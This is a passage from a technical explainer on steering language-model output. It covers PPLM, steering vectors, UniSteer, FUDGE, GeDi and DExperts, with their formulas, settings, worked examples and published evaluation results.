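The update rule contains only $p(a \mid x)$. Without the factor $p(x)$ from Bayes' rule, the text becomes incoherent. Uber's example of the result of maximizing positivity alone is "great great great great great". The classifier gives such text a very high score, much as an image classifier can give a high score to a meaningless pattern.

The first of PPLM's two safeguards is a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions, included in the gradient at every update. The penalty is mild because its weight is 0.01, so one nat of divergence cancels out a rise of only about 1% in the attribute probability.

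The second safeguard acts after the updates. If $p$ is the original distribution and $\tilde{p}$ the steered one, the program draws the next token from

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde{p}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\; p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean, equivalent to averaging the two sets of logits. At $\gamma_{gm} = 1$ only the steered distribution counts, and at 0 only the original. Values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well.

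A geometric mean heavily penalizes words to which the original model gives almost no probability. Suppose steering has raised two tokens to a probability of 0.20, one from 0.01 and the other from one in a million. With $\gamma_{gm} = 0.9$, their values before rescaling are 0.15 and 0.06. An arithmetic mean with the same weights would give both about 0.18.

### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Topic lists | Sentiment | Reducing toxicity |
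|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient scaling $\gamma$ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixing weight $\gamma_{gm}$ | 0.9 (0.8 for religion) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Tokens whose pairs change | Last 5 | All | All |
| Drafts per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Step size is the main control. Dathathri and colleagues varied it while keeping the prompt "The potato" and the science word list fixed. At 0.0001 the text was an ordinary description of a vegetable. At 0.01 it cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discussed electrons and atomic bonds. At 0.05 it began repeating the word "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 it did so almost immediately.

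The window limits how many recent tokens' stored pairs the program changes. With a window of 5, it changes each pair during at most five steps. This saves computation, and the researchers found that it made topic-steered text more fluent. When steering with classifiers, they changed the pairs for the whole text.

If the text repeats itself, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues suggest in the instructions published with their code that the user reduce the step size, raise the KL weight, lower the mixing weight, or stop the updates after a certain number of tokens. Two science samples collapsed at a step size of 0.03, but with updates for only the first 20 tokens, the text repeated itself much less and stayed on the subject of experiments and nutrition.

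These numbers are only starting points. According to the instructions, the best settings for the main version of the code differ from the paper's by a factor of about five because that version uses a different copy of GPT-2 and a different classifier. Anyone comparing a new method with PPLM has to use the original files or retune the settings.

Unlikely combinations of prompt and attribute need larger steps, usually two or three times the normal size. With such steps, PPLM gave "The food is awful" a positive continuation that praised the music and story of a rock musical. Other results are less neat. The prompt "The pizza" combined with the space word list produced a sentence about a restaurant's seating that ended in repetitions of "space".

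A user can also combine several attribute models and set the strength of each. A sample steered toward winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment began with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and then turned to praise for frozen food. Uber's researchers acknowledged that the text becomes less coherent when the model has to merge topics.

### Which part does the work?

PPLM steers the activations and also picks the best of several drafts, so Dathathri and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They compared plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with ranking, steering without ranking, and steering with ranking. To rank, they generated ten drafts, discarded the most repetitive, and kept those with the highest attribute scores, three for topics and one for sentiment.

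The topic test used seven word lists and 20 openings such as "In summary", with three samples for each combination, or 420 texts per variant. The sentiment test used 15 openings, two sentiments and three samples, or 90 texts. Nine professional annotators compared texts in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. They could choose the text that better fit the attribute, or answer "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

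| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

(The paper's prose swaps the first two topic figures.)

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from steering, though ranking could have helped more than it did. If 11% of drafts are on topic, a batch of ten contains about one on-topic draft, so perfect ranking that kept three drafts per batch would put roughly 35% of the kept drafts on topic. Ranking with the word list reached 15.8%, which suggests that the list ranks whole texts poorly, even though its gradient is useful.

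For sentiment, ranking alone did as well as steering alone. Dathathri and colleagues say this is because GPT-2 writes negative text fairly often, so ten drafts usually include some. That can't fully explain it, because ranking also raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 28.1%.

Steering alone also worked much better for positive sentiment than for negative, which the averages do not show. It raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative texts only from 34.8% to 37.8%. With a third classifier, for clickbait headlines, the share fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.3%. Yet steering with ranking beat ranking alone on all three, with 74.8% for positive text, 72.6% for negative text and 60.7% for clickbait. One possible reason is that steering produces more good drafts but also more broken ones, and ranking removes the broken ones. The fluency ratings fit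 this explanation, since steering alone lowered them by 0.75 points for sentiment texts and ranking recovered most of the loss. Perplexity barely changed (42.1 for GPT-2 and 41.8 for steering), so this automatic measure did not reflect the decline that readers noticed.

### PPLM against other methods

The researchers also compared steering plus ranking with three other methods. The first was CTRL, which they gave the closest control codes it had, such as "Christianity" for religion and a review rating of 5.0 for positive text. The second was weighted decoding, which changes the next-token probabilities directly and leaves the activations unchanged. The third was a GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write text that people rate as positive. Annotators judged the texts in pairs, so PPLM's score depends on which method it was compared with.

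| Opponent | Attribute | Texts per method | Opponent's score | PPLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 100 | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Topic | 420 | 35.7% | 47.8% |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 30 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 90 | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 tuned with reinforcement learning | Positive sentiment | 45 | 13.3% | 84.4% |

PPLM and CTRL performed about equally, with a sentiment gap of two texts out of 30. This is a good result for PPLM, which used a language model less than a quarter of CTRL's size and did not train it.

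The result for the tuned GPT-2 is harder to interpret. Another table in the same paper gives the human evaluators' score as 26.7%, and an automatic classifier rated 77.8% of the model's texts positive. PPLM scored higher than the tuned GPT-2 on either human figure, but the margin is uncertain.

Results for individual topics varied widely:

| Topic | GPT-2 | Steering with ranking | CTRL | Weighted decoding |
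|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 20.0% | 69.4% | 50% | 35.0% |
| Computers | 8.3% | 64.4% | 35% | 40.0% |
| Science | 24.4% | 61.7% | 40% | 40.0% |
| Religion | 5.2% | 54.2% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Space | 7.2% | 45.0% | no code | 10.0% |
| Legal | 6.7% | 40.6% | 25% | 63.3% |
| Military | 4.4% | 27.2% | no code | 33.3% |

Dathathri and colleagues describe computers and space as hard topics, but this is true only of steering without ranking, where the paper lists 5.8% and 4.7%. Those two figures may be misprints, because with them the seven topics average 33.8%, while the paper reports 46.9%.

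The researchers took weighted decoding's low scores as evidence that changing activations is better than changing probabilities, because only changing activations brings in related words that aren't on the list. But weighted decoding scored higher on two topics, and they tested a simple version of it, which they considered a weak baseline. For topics, it multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11, then drew from the five most probable tokens. A listed word that starts at 0.0001 rises to 0.0011, which is usually too low to make the top five. So the test shows that PPLM beats this version, but it is weaker evidence about changing probabilities in general.

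### Steering away from toxic text

PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on toxic online comments and used it to lower the toxicity score. They acknowledge that reversing the sign again would make the text more toxic. Four volunteers labeled the output.

Most of the test used adversarial triggers, which are nonsensical strings optimized to make GPT-2 produce racist text. The team made ten triggers with an earlier study's published code and generated 50 samples for each. Steering reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%), with a sharp drop for every trigger.

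The results for ordinary prompts were much less clear. The number of toxic texts out of 50 fell from 5 to 3 with the prompt "Asians" and from 6 to 2 with "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 with "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant. The paper says that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but its data support this only for the triggers, which ordinary users would not type.

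### Why PPLM doesn't sample from the exact conditional distribution

PPLM's starting point is the identity $p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid a) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(a \mid x)$$

The unknown constant $p(a)$ disappears from the gradient because it doesn't depend on $x$. The gradient can therefore point toward better texts even if we don't know how rare the attribute is.

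There is a sampler that uses such gradients and is exact in the long run, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. If $y$ is a continuous representation of a complete sample, it proposes a new one,

$$y' = y + \epsilon\, \nabla \log p(y \mid a) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\; \xi$$

where $\epsilon$ is a step size and $\xi$ is random noise. It then accepts or rejects the proposal, with a probability that corrects for the error of taking finite steps. After many rounds, the samples follow $p(y \mid a)$.

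Uber describes PPLM as an approximate implementation of the Langevin algorithm, but the approximation is loose. PPLM's update rule has no noise term and no accept-or-reject step, so its updates optimize the score instead of drawing samples. More updates raise the score further but don't bring the output closer to $p(x \mid a)$. The Langevin algorithm also revises the whole sample in every round, whereas PPLM never changes a token after drawing it.

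Even a perfect sampler would sample from the wrong distribution, because neither attribute model computes the completion probability. The word list scores the next token, and the classifier scores the text so far plus an average over possible next tokens. A review that opens with a complaint and ends with praise therefore scores poorly during the complaint, although the finished text would count as positive. The KL weight and the mixing weight also replace the factor $p(x)$ with an approximation, and ranking then favors the highest-scoring drafts over representative ones.

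*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020), which builds on PPLM, describes PPLM as a way to approximate the required distribution. Some later researchers returned to the original goal. According to *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023), several groups defined a target distribution over whole texts and tried to sample from it with Langevin-type algorithms.

### A reproduction, and the trouble with common words

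*PPLM Revisited*, a 2022 ICLR Blog Track post, reran the published code and got weaker results than the paper's examples suggest. It used the prompt "The potato" with the military word list. With the default settings, one of three texts contained a military word, and the context was closer to cooking than to war. After tuning, all three texts contained military words, but they had no real connection to potatoes.

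The team then tried 400 random combinations of settings, generating five short texts for each of 31 pairs of prompt and word list. Larger steps and a higher mixing weight gave lower perplexity but more repetition. The researchers concluded that fluency and variety require opposite changes to the settings. Some of the fall in perplexity may come from the repetition rather than from better fluency, since repetitive text is also predictable.

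Prompts steered better than word lists. A list of 50 machine-learning terms, with no prompt, produced text that was vaguely technical but not about machine learning. The prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset", with no list, produced text about machine learning. A list of question words never produced a question, but the prompt "What" with a question mark as the only listed token often did. The differences were plain, though the team judged the samples by reading them and didn't count successes.

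The machine-learning list failed partly because the text kept drifting toward "feature" and "dataset", the most common words on it. When the team checked this with a list of four words ("sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance"), most of the output was about sport.

The formula for the score explains why. Let $S$ be the total probability of the listed words. The gradient of $\log S$ with respect to the logit of a listed word $j$ is

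$$\frac{\partial \log S}{\partial \ell_j} = \frac{p_j}{S} - p_j$$

which is proportional to the word's current probability $p_j$. Suppose "sport" has a probability of 0.0009 and the other three words have 0.0001 between them. Then "sport" gets 90% of the push. The score doesn't reward covering the whole list, so the easiest way to raise it is to make the most common word more common. The same effect probably contributes to repetition, because a word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again.

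To counter this, the ICLR Blog Track team multiplied each word's probability by a weight before adding them up. In the example, a weight of 30 on the three rarer words would cut the share of "sport" to 23%. Higher weights on the rare words produced text that was closer to the technical subject, though still uneven.

Another experiment tested whether a word list can control style, using the thousand most common English words to try to make the text simpler. The share of words from the list rose from 61% to 79%, but common words don't necessarily make simple sentences, and the text wasn't clearly easier to read. Two standard readability formulas showed an improvement and two showed the opposite. At a large step size, sentences began with lowercase letters because the list had no capitalized words.

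### Steering vectors

Most of PPLM's computation goes into finding a new gradient for every token. A *steering vector* avoids this by adding the same change to the activations each time. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces the idea to work that began in 2019 with the different aim of making a fixed model produce one particular sentence. Subramani and colleagues used gradients to find a vector that made the model produce the sentence when added to its activations. In a small GPT-2, adding the vector once, at the first token and in a middle layer, recovered the sentences almost perfectly. Adding it to the input vectors or to the final output step worked badly, even at every token.

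They then used these vectors to steer sentiment. They found vectors for many positive and many negative sentences, averaged each group, and took the difference:

$$z_{\text{steer}} = \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength. In one example, the model generated "the desserts were very bland" at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but described the desserts as "very tasty" at 1.5. In the opposite direction, too much strength produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter", the same kind of failure as PPLM's.

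Current methods usually work directly with activations instead of searching for sentence vectors. Contrastive activation addition runs the model on examples with and without the attribute, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. It then adds a multiple of this difference at that layer while the model writes. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for cheerful text and (0.5, 1) for gloomy text. The difference is (1.5, 0), and adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (1, 3) to (1.75, 3). Turner and colleagues used the smallest version of this method, the difference between two opposing prompts.

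Once the vector has been computed, steering takes one addition per token at each chosen layer and no backward pass. But it adds the same vector at the same strength regardless of the text, whereas PPLM recomputes the gradient at each token and so can make smaller changes where the attribute doesn't fit. The basic method also has no counterpart to PPLM's fluency safeguards.

Recent work tries to make the change depend on more than a single direction. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) returns to gradients, this time to bring out step-by-step reasoning in models without instruction tuning. It describes conditional generation in terms of the activations $h$:

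$$p(x, h \mid a) = p(x \mid h)\,p(h \mid a)$$

Once the activations are fixed, the attribute has no further influence on the text. The model already supplies $p(x \mid h)$, so we only need to draw activations from $p(h \mid a)$. The paper notes that this is normally intractable, because the activations contain very many numbers and depend on the attribute in complicated ways. A steering vector can be seen as a crude substitute for this sampling, since it moves every activation by the same amount.

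In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to learn a distribution of this kind, with the attribute given as a written description such as "Be helpful". They did this because each fixed vector serves only one attribute, and combined vectors can interfere with each other. They took an activation $h_1$ from a text that fits the description, mixed it with random noise $h_0$ to get $(1-t)h_0 + t h_1$, and trained the new model to predict the direction $h_1 - h_0$ from the mixture, $t$ and the description. Following the predicted directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns noise into an activation typical of that description.

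To steer, the program takes a real activation and runs this process partway backward, toward noise, under a description of the current text, then forward again under a description of the desired text. The strength setting determines how far back it goes, so a weak edit keeps most of the original activation. A user can put several requirements into one description instead of adding vectors together. In tests on three language models, text steered this way expressed the requested personality traits more strongly than text steered with fixed vectors. But each language model needs its own steering model, trained on activations from about 270,000 examples. Like control codes, this method requires most of the effort during training, but the user can then describe the attribute in ordinary words.

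## Reweighting the next token

Next-token reweighting changes only a model's output probabilities, whereas PPLM and steering vectors change its activations. In principle, an exact rule determines how much to raise or lower each token's probability.

### The completion-probability rule

Let $x_{<i}$ be the text so far, $x_i$ a candidate for the next token, and $x_{\le i}$ the text with that token added. Bayes' rule for this one step gives

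$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; p(a \mid x_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})}$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the completion probability, the chance that the text will have the attribute if the model writes $x_i$ and then finishes on its own. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the rule multiplies each candidate's next-token probability by its completion probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

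Following this rule at every step produces the exact conditional distribution. When we multiply the steps together, the completion probability in each numerator cancels the denominator of the next step, which leaves

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\frac{p(a \mid x_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})} = \frac{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} = p(x \mid a)$$

With perfect completion probabilities, the operator would therefore never have to discard a draft, however rare the attribute.

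Suppose a model opens 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B. The attribute then appears in 10% of the texts that open with A and 90% of those that open with B.

| Opening | Model's probability | Completion probability | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Exact conditioning gives openings A and B equal weight because, out of 1,000 ordinary texts, 90 open with A and have the attribute, and 90 open with B and have it.

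Suppose a method enforces the attribute only at the last step, by blocking any final token that would leave the text without it. It still opens with A 90% of the time, so it produces texts in the wrong proportions, and in 82% of them it has to override the ending the model would have written. A test that checks only for the attribute would not detect the wrong proportions, because every text has the attribute.

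An overly cautious estimate causes some of the same error. If a method put the completion probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8, it would open with A 69% of the time instead of 50%. But only the ratios between candidates matter, so estimates of 0.05 and 0.45, which are half the true values, still give A and B equal weight.

The rule adds $\ln p(a \mid x_{\le i})$ to each candidate's logit. Anything else an operator adds is in effect a guess at this quantity. The true value can't be obtained for GPT-2, so the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

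### Shifting toward a keyword

The cheapest guess uses word similarity and needs no training. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, steered GPT-2 toward a keyword $w$ by changing the log-probability of each candidate word $v$ to

$$\ln p(v \mid x_{<i}) + \lambda \max\bigl(0, \cos(v, w)\bigr)$$

Here $\cos(v, w)$ is the cosine similarity of the two words' GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers based on which words tend to occur near it. The similarity is 1 for the keyword itself and around 0 for an unrelated word. With $\lambda = 5$, the keyword's probability is multiplied by $e^5 \approx 148$ before rescaling, and the probability of a word with a similarity of 0.6 is multiplied by $e^3 \approx 20$. The extra computation per token is little more than looking up these similarities.

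Boosting words similar to a keyword helps because they create a context in which the keyword fits. Pascual and colleagues generated 90-token texts that were meant to contain five unrelated keywords. At $\lambda = 10$, 52.0% of the keywords appeared when the method boosted only the keywords, and 72.6% appeared when it also boosted similar words. At $\lambda = 20$, the figures were 84.4% and 95.1%. Perplexity at $\lambda = 20$ was 226 with keywords alone and 99 with similar words, compared with 35 for unsteered text.

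To guarantee that every keyword appears, the method increases $\lambda$ exponentially as space runs out. Once there is only enough room for the missing keywords, it writes them regardless of the probabilities the model assigns them. This is last-step enforcement, as in the toy example, but the rising $\lambda$ gives each keyword a chance to appear earlier, where it fits.

In a test on 20 story titles with five keywords each, the steered text included every keyword. A GPT-2 that the team had fine-tuned to write stories from keywords included 72% of them. Its text also had a higher perplexity, at 89.4 compared with 48.8. Readers of ten news articles found the steered versions about as fluent as ordinary GPT-2 text and more consistent.

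The weakness is that a word gets the same boost regardless of the preceding text. "Ship" might lead toward "orbit" in a story about Mars but not in one about a harbor, and word similarity doesn't capture that difference. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) makes a related criticism, that the shift may be too rough and make the text less fluent.

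### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished texts

In *Fudge*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to estimate the completion probability directly. They labeled finished texts 1 if they had the attribute and 0 if they didn't, then gave every prefix of a text the same label as the whole. A formal text of 30 tokens thus yields 30 training examples, all labeled as formal, even the first, which is a single token.

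A standard way to train such a classifier $f$ is to minimize

$$-\sum_{\text{texts}} \sum_{i} \bigl[\, a \ln f(x_{\le i}) + (1-a) \ln\bigl(1 - f(x_{\le i})\bigr) \bigr]$$

If 100 training texts begin with the same words and 30 of them are formal, the classifier's best output for that opening is 0.3. The classifier therefore learns how likely a text is to end up formal when continued by whoever wrote the training texts. For two of their three tests, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2, the model they were steering, so the estimates applied to that model. For the third, on formality, they used labeled human writing, so the classifier learned how people tend to continue a text, which may differ from how the model being steered would continue it.

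At each step, FUDGE takes the model's 200 most probable tokens, runs the classifier on the text extended by each one, and multiplies and rescales as the rule requires. This is practical because the classifier is a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. FUDGE generated the 420 texts of the topic test in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

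The poetry test needs planning ahead. Given the first line of a couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line that had ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, and a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time. Ordinary GPT-2 and PPLM never did. In one case FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. (The automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, because it rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations.)

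The topic test used the word lists and openings from the PPLM paper. Human judges compared FUDGE with one other method at a time.

| Opponent | Opponent on topic | FUDGE on topic | Opponent's fluency | FUDGE's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Fixed boost for listed words | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM without ranking | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

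Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations is better than changing probabilities. FUDGE changes only probabilities and beat PPLM by 29 percentage points, so their baseline was probably weak because it evaluated only the next token. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because FUDGE's classifier was trained on 10 million texts and PPLM's word lists require no training.

Formality was harder to control. When FUDGE steered a Spanish–English translation model, the average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, also rose, from 17.0 to 18.0. A second model that rewrote the translations in a formal style reached 0.96 but lost much of the meaning, and BLEU fell to 7.9.

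### GeDi: two opposing control codes

FUDGE has to run its classifier once for every candidate, so the classifier has to be small. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary with two passes through a larger model. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters on texts that began with one of two opposing control codes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. One pass with each code gives the probability of every extended text under the wanted code $c$ and the unwanted code $\bar{c}$. Bayes' rule then gives

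$$p(c \mid x_{\le i}) = \frac{p(x_{\le i} \mid c)}{p(x_{\le i} \mid c) + p(x_{\le i} \mid \bar{c})}$$

This is the source-attribution calculation from CTRL with a uniform prior. An ordinary classifier of the same size would need a separate pass for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which would take about 25,000 times as much computation.

Although the formula contains only the text so far, it estimates a completion probability, which is the share of texts with this beginning that carry the label $c$. The estimate is for a collection of film reviews, half positive and half negative, rather than for GPT-2's own output.

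Here is one step for the text "The party was", with a three-word vocabulary. The numbers are invented, and the two codes are equally likely given the text so far.

| Next word | GPT-2 | "Positive" code | "Negative" code | $p(c \mid x_{\le i})$ | Product | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| dull | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| cinematic | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

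The small model was trained on film reviews, so it gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.60 under both the positive and the negative code. Generating text from it directly would produce a film review. In GeDi the two 0.60s cancel, and only the difference between the two codes changes GPT-2's probabilities.

A test with the openings of book chapters confirmed this. When the small model wrote the continuations itself, readers said that 61% of them resembled film reviews. When it only steered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, fewer than 5% did. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), readers rated the positive texts 3.73 for GeDi and 3.70 for PPLM, and the negative texts 2.15 and 2.57. GeDi was also far faster than PPLM. The large GPT-2 took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

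GeDi can also steer text toward topics that were not in its training data. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on correct and incorrect pairings of topic and text, using the codes "true" and "false" followed by the name of the topic. They trained on three of four news topics and tested on the fourth. When sports was left out, a classifier labeled 62% of the steered texts as sports, compared with 6% for unsteered GPT-2. When world news was left out, the share rose only from 22% to 30%.

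The version that produced these results departs from Bayes' rule in three ways:

- **A root.** In long texts the formula gives nearly 0 or nearly 1 for every candidate, which provides no guidance. Krause's team therefore took the $i$-th root of both probabilities, where $i$ is the length of the text.
- **A power.** They raised the resulting score to a power of 30 for sentiment and 150 for topics.
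- **A filter.** They ranked tokens by score, kept the best ones until these held a set share of the steered probability (30% for sentiment), and discarded the rest.

With settings tuned to give similar perplexity, the filter alone produced the right sentiment 95% of the time, almost as often as the filter and the power together (96%) and more often than the power alone (86%). So the sentiment results only partly support multiplying by a completion probability. For reducing toxicity, however, the power alone worked better than the filter alone.

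### DExperts: adding a difference in logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skipped the classification step. They fine-tuned one small model on text with the attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the fixed model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next token comes from

$$\text{softmax}\bigl(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\bigr) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left(\frac{p^+(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{p^-(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

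where $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers the other way, so one pair of models can make text either more positive or more negative.

In the party example, the columns for the two codes can serve as the expert and the anti-expert. The ratios are 9 for "fun", 1/9 for "dull" and 1 for "cinematic". At $\alpha = 1$, multiplying these ratios by GPT-2's probabilities gives 2.70, 0.07 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.94, 0.02 and 0.03. The two codes' probabilities for "cinematic" cancel as before, but "fun" gets a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.71.

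The two rules differ because the ratio in DExperts measures *odds*. A completion probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and one of 0.5 to odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule therefore favors "fun" over a neutral word by a factor of 1.8, and DExperts favors it by a factor of 9. For rare attributes the two nearly agree, because a probability of 0.01 and odds of 1 to 99 are almost equal. For common attributes DExperts steers harder than Bayes' rule even at $\alpha = 1$, and Liu's team used larger values of $\alpha$, 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment.

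As a safeguard, DExperts keeps only the fixed model's most probable tokens, those that together hold 90% of the probability, before adding anything to their scores. The experts can then reorder these tokens but can't bring back one to which the fixed model gave a low probability.

To test sentiment, Liu and colleagues steered a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 toward positive text. Without steering, GPT-2 writes positive continuations of neutral prompts about half the time, but all 25 of its sample continuations of the negative prompts they chose were negative.

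| Method | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Expert writing alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts, smallest experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| DExperts, largest experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The classifier that counted positive texts was trained on the same film reviews as the experts, which may favor DExperts. However, retraining GeDi on those reviews didn't improve its results, and human judges also preferred DExperts when the prompt and the target sentiment conflicted. The expert alone did best on negative prompts, but it tended to make every text about films.

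Small experts were nearly as good as large ones, which reduces the compute needed. Each sentiment expert was trained on fewer than 5,000 reviews, and training took about half a minute for the smallest size and three minutes for the largest. About 650 comments were enough for the toxicity experts to match GeDi. Generating a 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds with GPT-2 alone, 0.19 to 0.33 with DExperts, 0.28 with GeDi and 25 seconds with PPLM.

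GeDi and DExperts need only the fixed model's output, so both teams could steer versions of GPT-3 even though OpenAI hadn't released the weights. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens, so both teams reweighted those and gave every other token a probability of zero. Krause's team used a 345-million-parameter model to steer a 175-billion-parameter one, and the share of toxic texts on difficult prompts fell from 57% to 21%.

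### The strength exponent

In its simplest form, the strength setting is a power $\omega$ on the completion probability:

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; p(a \mid x_{\le i})^{\omega}$$

At $\omega = 0$ the model's output distribution is unchanged, and at $\omega = 1$ this is the exact rule. At any other value, terms from successive steps don't cancel, because the sum that rescales one step no longer equals the numerator of the step before.

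In the toy example, setting $\omega = 2$ gives products of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for B, so the method opens with B 90% of the time. If the attribute is a plain fact about the finished text, such as having twelve syllables, exact conditioning already guarantees it. A higher power then doesn't make any text more compliant, and only shifts the mixture toward openings that are easy to continue compliantly.

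Applying a power token by token also differs from applying it to finished texts, as in the earlier film-review example. When $a$ is a plain fact about a finished text, $p(a \mid x)$ is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing and A and B would stay equal. The token-by-token version squares an average over possible endings, while the whole-text version averages the squares.

Yang and Klein chose not to add a strength setting to FUDGE, noting that it would be trivial to add but would depart from the Bayesian factorization. Raising the classifier's estimates to a power above 1 can still help correct them when they are too cautious. With the earlier estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, a power of about 1.58 restores equal weight to A and B. In real text, however, nobody knows the right power, and it will differ between positions.

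The values that different papers report aren't comparable either. GeDi's power of 30 is less extreme than it looks because it acts on a score that the root has flattened. Suppose the text so far is neutral and a candidate is twice as likely under the wanted code as under the unwanted one. At the 20th token, the root and the power together favor this candidate over a neutral one by a factor of 1.67, compared with 1.33 from Bayes' rule alone. At the 100th token the factor is only 1.11, so the same setting steers strongly at the start of a text and weakly later.

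### Several attributes at once

If a text should have attributes $a$ and $b$, the rule calls for the probability that the finished text will have both. The usual shortcut multiplies the separate estimates, or equivalently adds their logarithms to the logits:

$$\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \ln p(a \mid x_{\le i}) + \ln p(b \mid x_{\le i})$$

FUDGE combined three classifiers in its poetry test, one for rhythm, one for rhyme and one for the end of the sentence. An operator can add or remove a classifier without retraining the others. The DExperts formula would also allow several experts, although Liu's team didn't try this.

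Multiplying the attributes' probabilities is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. Suppose half of the possible continuations rhyme and half have the right rhythm. Multiplication gives 0.25, but the share with both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the error were proportionally the same for every candidate, rescaling would cancel it. It does not cancel when one candidate makes the two attributes compatible and another makes them conflict.

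Topics pose a different problem, because a text about space doesn't have to use every word on the space list. FUDGE's topic classifier estimates whether a given word will appear later in the text. For a list of $N$ words, the method adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p(w_j \text{ appears later} \mid x_{\le i})$$

with $\lambda = 4$, which corresponds roughly to picking four words at random and requiring all of them. Doubling the chance of a rare word adds as much to this sum as doubling the chance of a common one. PPLM's score takes the logarithm of a sum instead, which is why the most common word on a list could dominate it.

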